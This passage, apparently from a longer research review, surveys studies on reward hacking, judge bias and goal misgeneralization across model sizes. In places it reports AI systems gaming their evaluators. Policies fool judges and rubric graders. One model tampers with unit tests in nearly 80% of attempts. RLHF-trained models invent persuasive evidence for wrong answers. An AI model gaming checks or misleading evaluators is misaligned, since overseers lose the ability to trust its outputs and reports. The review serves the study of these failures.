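So once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization has no more information to use. In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log *M* for all three sizes. On this curve, the score rises very slowly with more data, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log *M*) by only 1.4. From the extra comparisons, a reward model also learns more about the gold model, including its errors. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences for future work.

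The most extensive recent comparison of model sizes concerns creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the gold model's verdicts, and used those judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some judges gave a verdict directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

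With direct judges, larger policies wrote stories that the gold model rated higher, and so did policies trained with larger judges, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest gold rating, but its rating peaked around training step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked close to the end of the 460 or so recorded steps. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data don't establish this. The earlier peaks seem to conflict with the policy-size comparison by Gao and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence rather than by training steps, and a larger policy may simply change more per step.

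In one run with a highly rated policy, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. The gold model compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalize repetition across hundreds of them. Its main ranking is also in some doubt. It rated policies trained by direct judges above those trained by reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons, although the reasoning judges had predicted its verdicts more accurately beforehand. When a different and much larger judge compared stories from the two kinds of policy, the direct judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the gold model may share some preferences with the direct judges because it also gives direct verdicts. That would be a shared error of the kind in the calculation.

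### Standards from another source

One remedy is to use a standard from a different source, so that it shares fewer errors with the training signal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers checked its grades with a panel of three leading models from different companies and counted how many newly credited criteria all three models rejected.

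With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. The share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so policy size again made little difference. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow.

The panel removes errors peculiar to one company's model, but its members used the same rubrics as the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubrics preferred the trained model, while strong judges without them preferred the model as it was before training, even when training had used the stronger grader. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so every judge that used them shared that bias.

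Judges from other sources may also share weaknesses, such as a bias toward fluent answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter policy, given enough training, learned to mislead much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Researchers can also plant errors in the grader deliberately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that does this by adding chosen biases, so researchers know at least one of the grader's errors in advance and can watch whether a policy learns to exploit it.

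### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer without judging its quality. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used school mathematics problems with known numerical answers to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to convince a judge, which did not see those answers, that their solutions were correct. Under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 68% to 100%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Under a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

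Wang also ran a control in which the program's check supplied the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with correct rewards, so the judge's mistakes may not be why it failed to improve under the 7-billion-parameter judge. Without this control, we might have concluded that the smaller policy had learned the wrong goal when it lacked the capability to improve.

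Within a model family, policies fooled larger judges less. But judges of similar size from different families varied widely in how much they were fooled. For three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the policy eventually got the judge to accept between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers that the judge would at first have rejected. The effect of policy size depended on the judge and the measure.

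A checkable answer is still an imperfect standard. Wang examined a sample of 300 solutions that a judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread the answer in 17 of them. Developers usually check code with tests, but passing the tests is a proxy for working software. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) recounts an OpenAI experiment in which the grader checked only whether the tests passed. The model learned to tamper with the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. Programs also can't check most of what developers want from an assistant, such as honesty about uncertain matters.

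### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Reward models often explain their verdicts, so their stated reasons can be checked too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a reward model picks the better answer but gives an unsound reason. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer has bullet points.

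Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with nearly equal accuracy. On one benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 74.1% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model 74.7%. But the reasons given were unsound in 40% of the 14-billion model's correct verdicts and 59% of the 32-billion model's. When the same policy was trained against each, its reward rose steadily with both, but its performance on other tests improved with the 14-billion model and collapsed with the 32-billion one. The two reward models differ in training as well as size, so this comparison does not show a trend with scale. Across a small set of reward models, the share of cases with both a right verdict and a sound reason correlated with the resulting policies' performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

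Further training on verdicts alone made the 14-billion-parameter model slightly more accurate (75.5%), but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this increase. When Lai and colleagues also rewarded sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share with unsound reasons fell to 29%. They also report that more capable models generally give fewer unsound reasons, which is some evidence that scale brings reward models closer to the intended basis for a verdict.

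That evidence depends on another model's judgment of which reasons are sound. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and also judged whether each reward model's reason matched them. Given that role, it is unsurprising that Gemini had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on the same benchmark, at 5.6%. Lai and colleagues did validate its judgments against human annotators, and they acknowledge that a verdict can have more than one good justification. A written reason also may not be what produced the verdict. A reward model could learn to mention sympathy and still choose an answer because of its bullet points. To find out, we would have to remove the bullet points and see whether its choice changed.

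## Human and model judges who favor fluent answers

A judge's preference for bullet points distorts a comparison between two models only when one uses more bullet points than the other. Comparisons across model sizes are especially prone to this kind of distortion because larger models may write longer, more fluent and more confident answers. If they do, the effect of the judge's bias increases with model size, which is the variable the researchers are studying.

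### How a taste for style produces a scale trend

Suppose a judge compares an answer from a larger model with one from a smaller model, and let *p* be the probability that the judge prefers the larger model's answer. If Δ*Q* is the larger model's lead in quality and Δ*S* is its lead in style, a simple model of the judge is

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = 1.0 Δ*Q* + 0.8 Δ*S*.

When the two answers are equally good but the larger model's answer has one more unit of style, the log-odds that it wins are 0.8. The larger model therefore wins 69% of these comparisons, since *p* = 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69.

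If each model in a family of four has one more unit of style than the last but gives no better answers, the three larger models win 69%, 83% and 92% of comparisons against the smallest. A second family, in which each step adds 0.8 units of quality and no style, produces the same win rates. Collecting more votes makes these figures more precise but doesn't help to tell the families apart. A larger model that loses half a unit of quality and gains one unit of style still wins 57% of the time. A reward model that learns from this judge will tend to learn the same weight on style, which is one way a trained reward model and a gold reward model can end up sharing an error.

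### Crowdworkers and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much weight people give to accuracy and to tone. In their first experiment, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less.

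For the second experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction that told the models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples as a more careful standard. Leaving out refusals, these were the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
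|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Ranking the three conditions by the crowdworkers' marks would have reversed their true order. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks are an imperfect standard. They also found that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. That explains why the true error rate was lower for cautious answers, but not why the crowdworkers marked errors in them at a higher rate.

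Two of the models, with 6 and 52 billion parameters, came from Cohere's Command family. In this experiment the crowdworkers gave the larger one a higher quality rating (3.72 against 3.51) and marked fewer factual errors in its answers (3.7% against 5.2%). But they missed most of the errors, and how many they missed depended on the tone of the answer. The gap of 1.5 percentage points could therefore mean that the larger model made fewer errors or that its tone led the crowdworkers to miss more of them.

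In the same study, assertiveness did not always increase with model size. At a given level of rated quality, the 52-billion-parameter Command model was the least assertive, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat was the most assertive. Hosking and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback made Llama 2 more assertive, although the two models differ in many other ways. Researchers studying scale therefore have to measure the style of their own models instead of inferring it from size.

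### Imitation models that raters liked

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by fine-tuning base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal or better.

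On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after the imitation training, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models had learned how ChatGPT's answers look. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, as judged by GPT-4, and when ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did too 81% of the time, up from 13%. Part of the fall in the factual scores may be an artifact, since the test counts only exact matches and a model trained on conversations may put the right answer inside a longer sentence. But the imitation models didn't improve on tests of general knowledge or programming either.

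With more imitation data, the crowdworkers' ratings soon leveled off and test scores stayed flat or fell, but both rose with larger base models. So the raters badly misjudged how close the imitation models were to ChatGPT, yet they were right that the larger imitation models were better than the smaller ones. A biased judge can still get the direction of a scale trend right when quality improves. The magnitude of the trend is harder to trust, and this series has only three model sizes, the smallest from an older model family.

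The wrong answers here are mostly capability failures, because the imitation models lacked the facts. A model that lacks a fact can still answer "I don't know", but imitation training seems to teach it to guess instead. Gudibande and colleagues warn that this may happen when a model is trained on answers from a system with more knowledge.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models to please judges and then measured the effect on people, which neither of those studies did. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they used two reward models in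 turn, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then asked people to judge 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on test cases of their own. Approval rose after training, while correctness hardly changed. The false positive rate, which is how often people approved an answer that was in fact wrong, rose in every setting:

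| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the rise. The trained models also invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued more consistently. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

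In a later critique of the training setup, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, while the average passage has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. When the critics ran the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

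Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but showed the whole passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the change of model or prompt was enough to stop the decline. In their summary, the critics attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

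Wen and colleagues replied that the design was realistic, because common training software cuts off long inputs and people with little time can't check a long article against every answer. They still describe the effect as unintended, but allow that intention is a matter of degree. Their defense is only partly convincing, because a reviewer who has three minutes with an article can still catch some errors, while the reward model had no article at all.

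The critics did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers stands. But it is no longer evidence that ordinary training has this effect on a reading task, because when a model can't see the relevant part of a passage, its wrong answer is a capability failure, however persuasive the argument. The programming result holds up better. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Nobody varied model size in either task, so the work shows at most how a trend in approval across model sizes could mislead.

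### Length and what replaces it

Length is the best-known style bias. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, is the standard reference on how this preference carries over to reward models. In one of its cases, according to Wen and colleagues, a model trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes produced long answers of lower quality.

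Judges' preference for long answers is well known, so developers watch for length, and a model trained to please judges may then do so in other ways. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after reinforcement learning, one that reasons before it answers and one that does not. The reasoning version didn't necessarily write longer answers, and it used fewer bullet lists, but it used more engagement bait, phrases designed to keep the user talking. Anyone who measured only length and lists might have concluded that the reasoning version depended less on surface features. A comparison of model sizes that measured only length could lead to the same mistake.

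### Benchmarks that set content against style

A more direct approach is to build conflict items for style. LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark for language models used as judges, pairs an answer that follows an instruction with one that departs from it, and in many pairs the worse answer is more appealing on the surface. RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, includes a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, both written in several styles, from terse to detailed and heavily formatted. A comparison counts as easy when the correct answer has the richer style and hard when the incorrect one does.

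Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, report RM-Bench results for two sizes of reward model from the Qwen3 family, trained on the same preference data. They trained each size both in the ordinary way and with their own method, which rewrites the preferred answer to remove surface features such as formatting and tone. The method then measures how much the reward model's output changes and gives less weight in training to pairs where it changes a lot.

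The logistic model from the start of this section turns these scores into rough weights. If content contributes *A* to the log-odds of choosing the correct answer and style contributes *B*, the log-odds are *A* + *B* on easy comparisons and *A* − *B* on hard ones. Solving for *A* and *B* gives the last two columns.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Content (*A*) | Style (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
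| 4 billion, ordinary training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 8 billion, ordinary training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 4 billion, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 8 billion, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 1.21 | 1.03 |

With ordinary training, the larger reward model did no better on easy comparisons and 8.5 points better on hard ones. A general gain in ability would have raised both scores, so this is evidence that the larger model relied less on style. It still did no better than chance when style favored the wrong answer. The change in training method helped the smaller model about as much as doubling its size, so one could easily mistake a difference in training for an effect of scale.

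The weights are rough because they are calculated as if every comparison had the same gap in content and in style. The two model sizes also had different limits on text length during training (2,048 tokens against 4,096). About three-quarters of the larger model's gain in overall accuracy came from safety items, while its accuracy on code fell slightly.

Liu and colleagues also list scores for two reward models from the Skywork project. The 27-billion-parameter model scores lower than the 8-billion-parameter model overall (67.3% against 70.1%) and on easy comparisons (78.0% against 89.0%), but higher on hard ones (54.9% against 46.6%). Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether we use the average or the conflict items. The two models start from different base models, so this comparison doesn't isolate size either.

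Other tests change the wording but not the content. The reWordBench benchmark rewrites reward models' inputs in ways that should not change which answer is better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for rewordings that reverse a verdict. In one example, a reward model correctly prefers the answer that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776. The researchers then add a warning to this answer that it may be misleading, and add a sentence to the wrong answer, July 4, calling it helpful and safe. The reward model switches to July 4. Such a search shows that failures exist but not how often they occur in ordinary use, and scale trends depend on that rate. Judges also have more specific biases, such as a preference for text to which a language model assigns high probability or for answers that agree with the user, and these need separate tests.

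### Adjusting for style statistically

The easiest correction is to fit a regression to the judge's votes, with one term for each model and others for measured features such as length, headings and lists. Researchers then rank the models using only the model terms. Chatbot Arena publishes rankings of this kind. The method works if the measured features cover everything about style that sways the judge, and if those features are unrelated to quality among answers from the same model.

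Both conditions can fail. Suppose length accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8 style weight and a confident tone for the other 0.3, and that the two vary independently across answers. If a larger model's answers are one unit higher on each and the regression measures only length, the corrected log-odds still include the 0.3 from tone. The larger model then has a corrected win rate of 57% even though its answers are no better in quality.

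It is just as easy to overcorrect for length, since an answer may be longer because it includes a step the user needs. If 0.3 of the 0.8 that the regression attributes to length actually reflects better content, then removing all of it produces a tie when the larger model should have won 57% of the comparisons. Researchers can't tell from the votes alone whether the longer answers are better. Someone has to check, and that judgment is what the researchers were trying to obtain.

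### Matched pairs and planted errors

Researchers can hold style constant instead of estimating its effect, either by comparing only answers of similar length and format or by having both answers rewritten in one style. Selecting similar answers changes what the test measures, because if larger models usually write longer answers, the matched pairs will contain their unusually short ones. Rewriting can alter the content. Liu and colleagues caution that even their simple rule-based edits may remove useful information or leave some of the style behind. When Hosking and colleagues asked for a cautious tone, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the true rate of factual errors changed too. Some of what looks like style is also part of the intended goal. An answer is better if it expresses uncertainty when the model is uncertain, and rewriting every answer to sound equally confident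 removes that advantage.

When researchers plant errors in a text, they know where the errors are without relying on any judge. They change one fact in a good answer, leave the wording otherwise intact, and see whether a judge notices. If they plant the same errors in texts from models of every size, they can also measure whether judges miss more of them in the larger models' prose.

Suppose that a smaller and a larger model each make an error in 20% of their answers, and that judges catch 60% of the smaller model's errors and 15% of the larger one's. The observed error rates are 12% and 3%, which looks like a fourfold improvement. One way to correct for this is to plant errors in each model's text and divide its observed error rate by the share of planted errors that judges catch. If those shares are 60% for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, the corrected rates are 20% and 10%.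 The correction removes part of the false trend, but the larger model still appears to make half as many errors.

That remaining gap arises because planted errors can be easier to catch than the ones the larger model makes by itself. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that belonged to a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, but the same pool of workers missed most of the factual errors. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with an automated detector that uses a model's internal activity. The detector scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing earns 50%, when tested on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues trained themselves.

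### Experts with time and tools

The remaining option is to use better judges. The reading task used by Wen and colleagues took its answer key from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, and its programming task had an average of 34 tests per problem. Standards like these exposed the reviewers' mistakes. Tools alone were not enough. The programming reviewers could run the code and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), but their error rate still rose from 31% to 46%. Many wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote. Hosking and colleagues had told their crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay, 60 pence per pair at a median of more than £13 an hour, implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

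An expert with unlimited time will catch more errors, but careful checking takes a long time, and measuring a trend across model sizes requires many checked answers. A study needs about 1,100 from each of two models of different sizes to detect a difference between error rates of 20% and 25%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples in all. Experts may also prefer confident answers outside their specialty, as crowd workers do, and they may be least used to looking for the errors that only larger models make.

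## Ambiguous training followed by tests where goal and proxy disagree

When researchers choose both the intended goal and the proxy, a program can work out which answer fits each one, so they don't need a judge. These experiments have four steps.

1. Train a model on examples where the goal and the proxy call for the same answer.
2. Check on new examples of the same kind that the model has learned the task.
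3. Test the model on conflict items.
4. Score its answers against the goal and, separately, against the proxy.

Training data are ambiguous when they reward the goal and the proxy equally. Which one a model learns then depends on its inductive bias, the patterns that its design and earlier training make it more likely to pick up. If larger models learned the goal more often from the same data, that would be direct evidence that scale favors the goal over that proxy.

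### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses a video game called CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still ran skillfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

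An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin had some influence on its path. New agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels went for it far more reliably.

Running to the end of a level fits more than one proxy, such as "move right" and "move to the wall". To separate them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which fits "move right". But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. So two parts of the system had learned different proxies, which levels with solid walls would not have revealed.

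The intended goal can be uncertain too. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the developers cared about shape and not color, and the training was consistent with either goal.

### How many counterexamples training needs

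In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied in more detail how agents learn when a few training levels separate the goal from the proxy. They call a level non-distinguishing if every strategy that is best for the proxy is also best for the goal. Only training on distinguishing levels can therefore penalize an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly.

The researchers built three maze games in which a mouse collects things. In the first, the mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the proxy is to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up a key. Keys are usually scarce, so the proxy is to collect as many keys as possible. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguish the goal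 from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

With standard training, the mouse followed the proxy in the corner and key games until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the corner game, a 1% share was not enough, even though it comes to roughly 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from its usual corner at the training settings Abdel Sadek and colleagues list. In the dish game, 1% was enough, although the researchers had deliberately made the proxy easier to learn by encoding the dish six times in the mouse's view and the cheese only once. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

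A low reward on the distinguishing levels could also mean that the mouse gets lost in them. The researchers ruled this out with two measurements. On non-distinguishing levels, the mouse earned high rewards in nearly every condition, so it had learned to find its way. They also scored the trained agents with a second reward function for the proxy, which they never used in training. In the corner game, this function gives one point for the first visit to the corner. Where the reward for cheese was low, the reward for the corner was high. If both had been low, a capability failure or some third target would have been more likely.

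A proxy can be hard to score. In the key game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found no simple reward function for the proxy, so they measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. The test levels had only three chests, so any keys beyond three were useless.

The same paper proposes a remedy based on regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets on a level and the best reward possible there. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so a training method that replays high-regret levels will repeat the rare distinguishing ones. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, when given the best possible reward for each level, worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. Without that information, it did worse than standard training in the key game. The method also assumes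 that the reward is correct on the rare levels, a strong assumption when the rewards come from people.

Neither of these studies varied the size of the agent. For evidence on scale we have to turn to language models.

### Grammar and surface features

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five surface features. In one task, a model learns to sort sentences into two classes. Sentences in the first class have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", and those in the second have neither feature. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the model's classifications show which rule it learned.

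Each question has only two possible answers, so every answer that is wrong by the grammar rule is right by the surface rule, and scoring the surface rule separately adds no information. A model that guesses scores 50% on both rules, so the researchers first trained each model on unambiguous versions of the tasks and discarded its results for any feature it could not learn. They measured the remaining results with a correlation that runs from −1 (always the surface rule) to 1 (always the grammar rule). If errors are spread evenly over the two classes, this equals twice the accuracy minus one.

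Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Models pretrained on 100 million words could learn all four grammar features from unambiguous examples, and those pretrained on less could still learn two. Learning to prefer a feature evidently takes much more text than learning to recognize it. After ambiguous training, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base followed the grammar rule with some regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

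The researchers also measured how strong each preference was by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that fitted only the grammar rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammar rule between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. This measure can detect differences in the strength of preference among models that all follow the proxy when the data are fully ambiguous.

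The results depended heavily on the choice of proxy. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favored a rule based on whether the sentence was in title case. Someone who tested only length would have concluded that RoBERTa prefers grammar from early on.

This trend is across amounts of pretraining data, not model sizes. The researchers also chose the model size separately for each amount of text, allowing smaller models when there was less text. RoBERTa-base also differed from the others in its sources, which included news and other web text, so more text may not be the only reason for its stronger preference for grammar.

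### Word overlap in larger models

Two studies did vary model size in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often succeed at this task by checking whether the two sentences share the same words. This proxy fails on a pair such as "The editor thanked the author" and "The author thanked the editor".

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, trained base versions (a little over 100 million parameters) and large versions (about 350 million) of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a standard inference dataset. They then tested the models on sentence pairs with high word overlap from a diagnostic set called HANS. The second sentence follows from the first in half of these pairs, so overlap points to the right answer only half the time.

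The log-odds calculation used above for content and style also helps to interpret the results. Here *A* is the weight on meaning and *B* is the weight on overlap.

| Model and training | Overlap right | Overlap wrong | Meaning (*A*) | Overlap (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, one pass | 97.3% | 3.6% | 0.15 | 3.44 |
| BERT-large, one pass | 91.1% | 27.6% | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| BERT-base, six passes | 62.0% | 43.5% | 0.11 | 0.38 |
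| BERT-large, six passes | 82.6% | 68.0% | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| RoBERTa-base, one pass | 99.4% | 9.7% | 1.44 | 3.67 |
| RoBERTa-large, one pass | 99.8% | 81.4% | 3.84 | 2.37 |
| RoBERTa-base, six passes | 98.0% | 76.8% | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| RoBERTa-large, six passes | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.01 | 1.51 |

The larger model always did better on items where overlap gave the wrong answer. After one pass through the training data, RoBERTa's score on these items rose from 9.7% for the smaller model to 81.4% for the larger, while its score on the ordinary test set rose only from 85.9% to 87.8%.

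Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by subtracting the second column of scores from the first. This gap can be misleading because it doesn't reflect overall accuracy. BERT-base after six passes and RoBERTa-large after one pass have almost the same gap, 18.5 and 18.4 points, but RoBERTa-large averages 91% on the two kinds of pair. BERT-base averages 53%, which is close to guessing, because it had stopped following the proxy without learning the goal.

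The last two columns suggest that, after one pass, the larger models gave more weight to meaning and less to overlap than the smaller models did. After six passes, they still gave more weight to meaning, but no less to overlap. Their advantage then came from reading the sentences better, which is an improvement in capability. These weights are rough, especially for RoBERTa, because near 100% a difference of half a percentage point changes the log-odds a lot. *B* also includes any general tendency to answer that the second sentence follows.

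The results for paraphrase detection, where a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, were less encouraging. The larger models again did better on the conflict items, but the best of them got only 42% right. In two of four comparisons, the gap between the two kinds of item was slightly wider for the larger model.

*Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) tested a wider range of model sizes on all of HANS, where guessing scores 50%. From BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) to BERT-medium (41.7 million), accuracy rose from 67% to 80% on the ordinary test but stayed between 50% and 52% on HANS. HANS accuracy then rose to 69% for BERT-base and 78% for BERT-large. A study that stopped at BERT-medium would have found steady improvement at the task but no shift away from the proxy.

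Much of this depends on details of training. BERT-base scored only 54% on HANS when trained with different, widely used code. Changing the code therefore made a larger difference (15 points) than going from BERT-base to BERT-large (9 points). An ALBERT model, which reuses its parameters across layers, scored 69% with only 11 million parameters.

Bhargava and colleagues also found that overlap still affected the smaller of these models when they were unsure. They took training examples that BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had found hard and inserted random letters into some of the words. The models then got more of the pairs right where the second sentence follows from the first (by 18 and 12 points) and fewer right where it contradicts the first (by 29 and 8 points). One might expect the opposite, since the inserted letters left fewer matching words. The researchers suggest that the models fell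 back on whatever overlap remained.

### Rare counterexamples

The inference training set was not fully ambiguous. According to Bandel and colleagues, fewer than 0.1% of its roughly 393,000 examples contradict the overlap proxy. Both studies cite Tu and colleagues (2020), who traced better results on HANS to such counterexamples. According to Bhargava and colleagues' summary of that work, models take longer to learn from the counterexamples, and longer training doesn't help if researchers remove them.

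Larger models may therefore start with no stronger preference for meaning over overlap, and may just learn more from the few examples that separate the two. Bandel and colleagues looked for the source of this ability in pretraining. They sorted 3,000 new sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then compared how well base and large models predicted each kind. The large models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was only 4 to 8% lower on probable sentences, but 15 to 33% lower on improbable ones. This fits the idea that larger models handle rare cases better, but the evidence is indirect because the test involved no inference task and no proxy.

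If larger models need fewer counterexamples, developers can help them by adding a few, and a larger model may learn the intended goal from data on which a smaller one learns the proxy. But this ability gives larger models no advantage when the training data contain no counterexamples, and it could do harm if the rare examples are mislabeled.

### Rules and resemblance in a prompt

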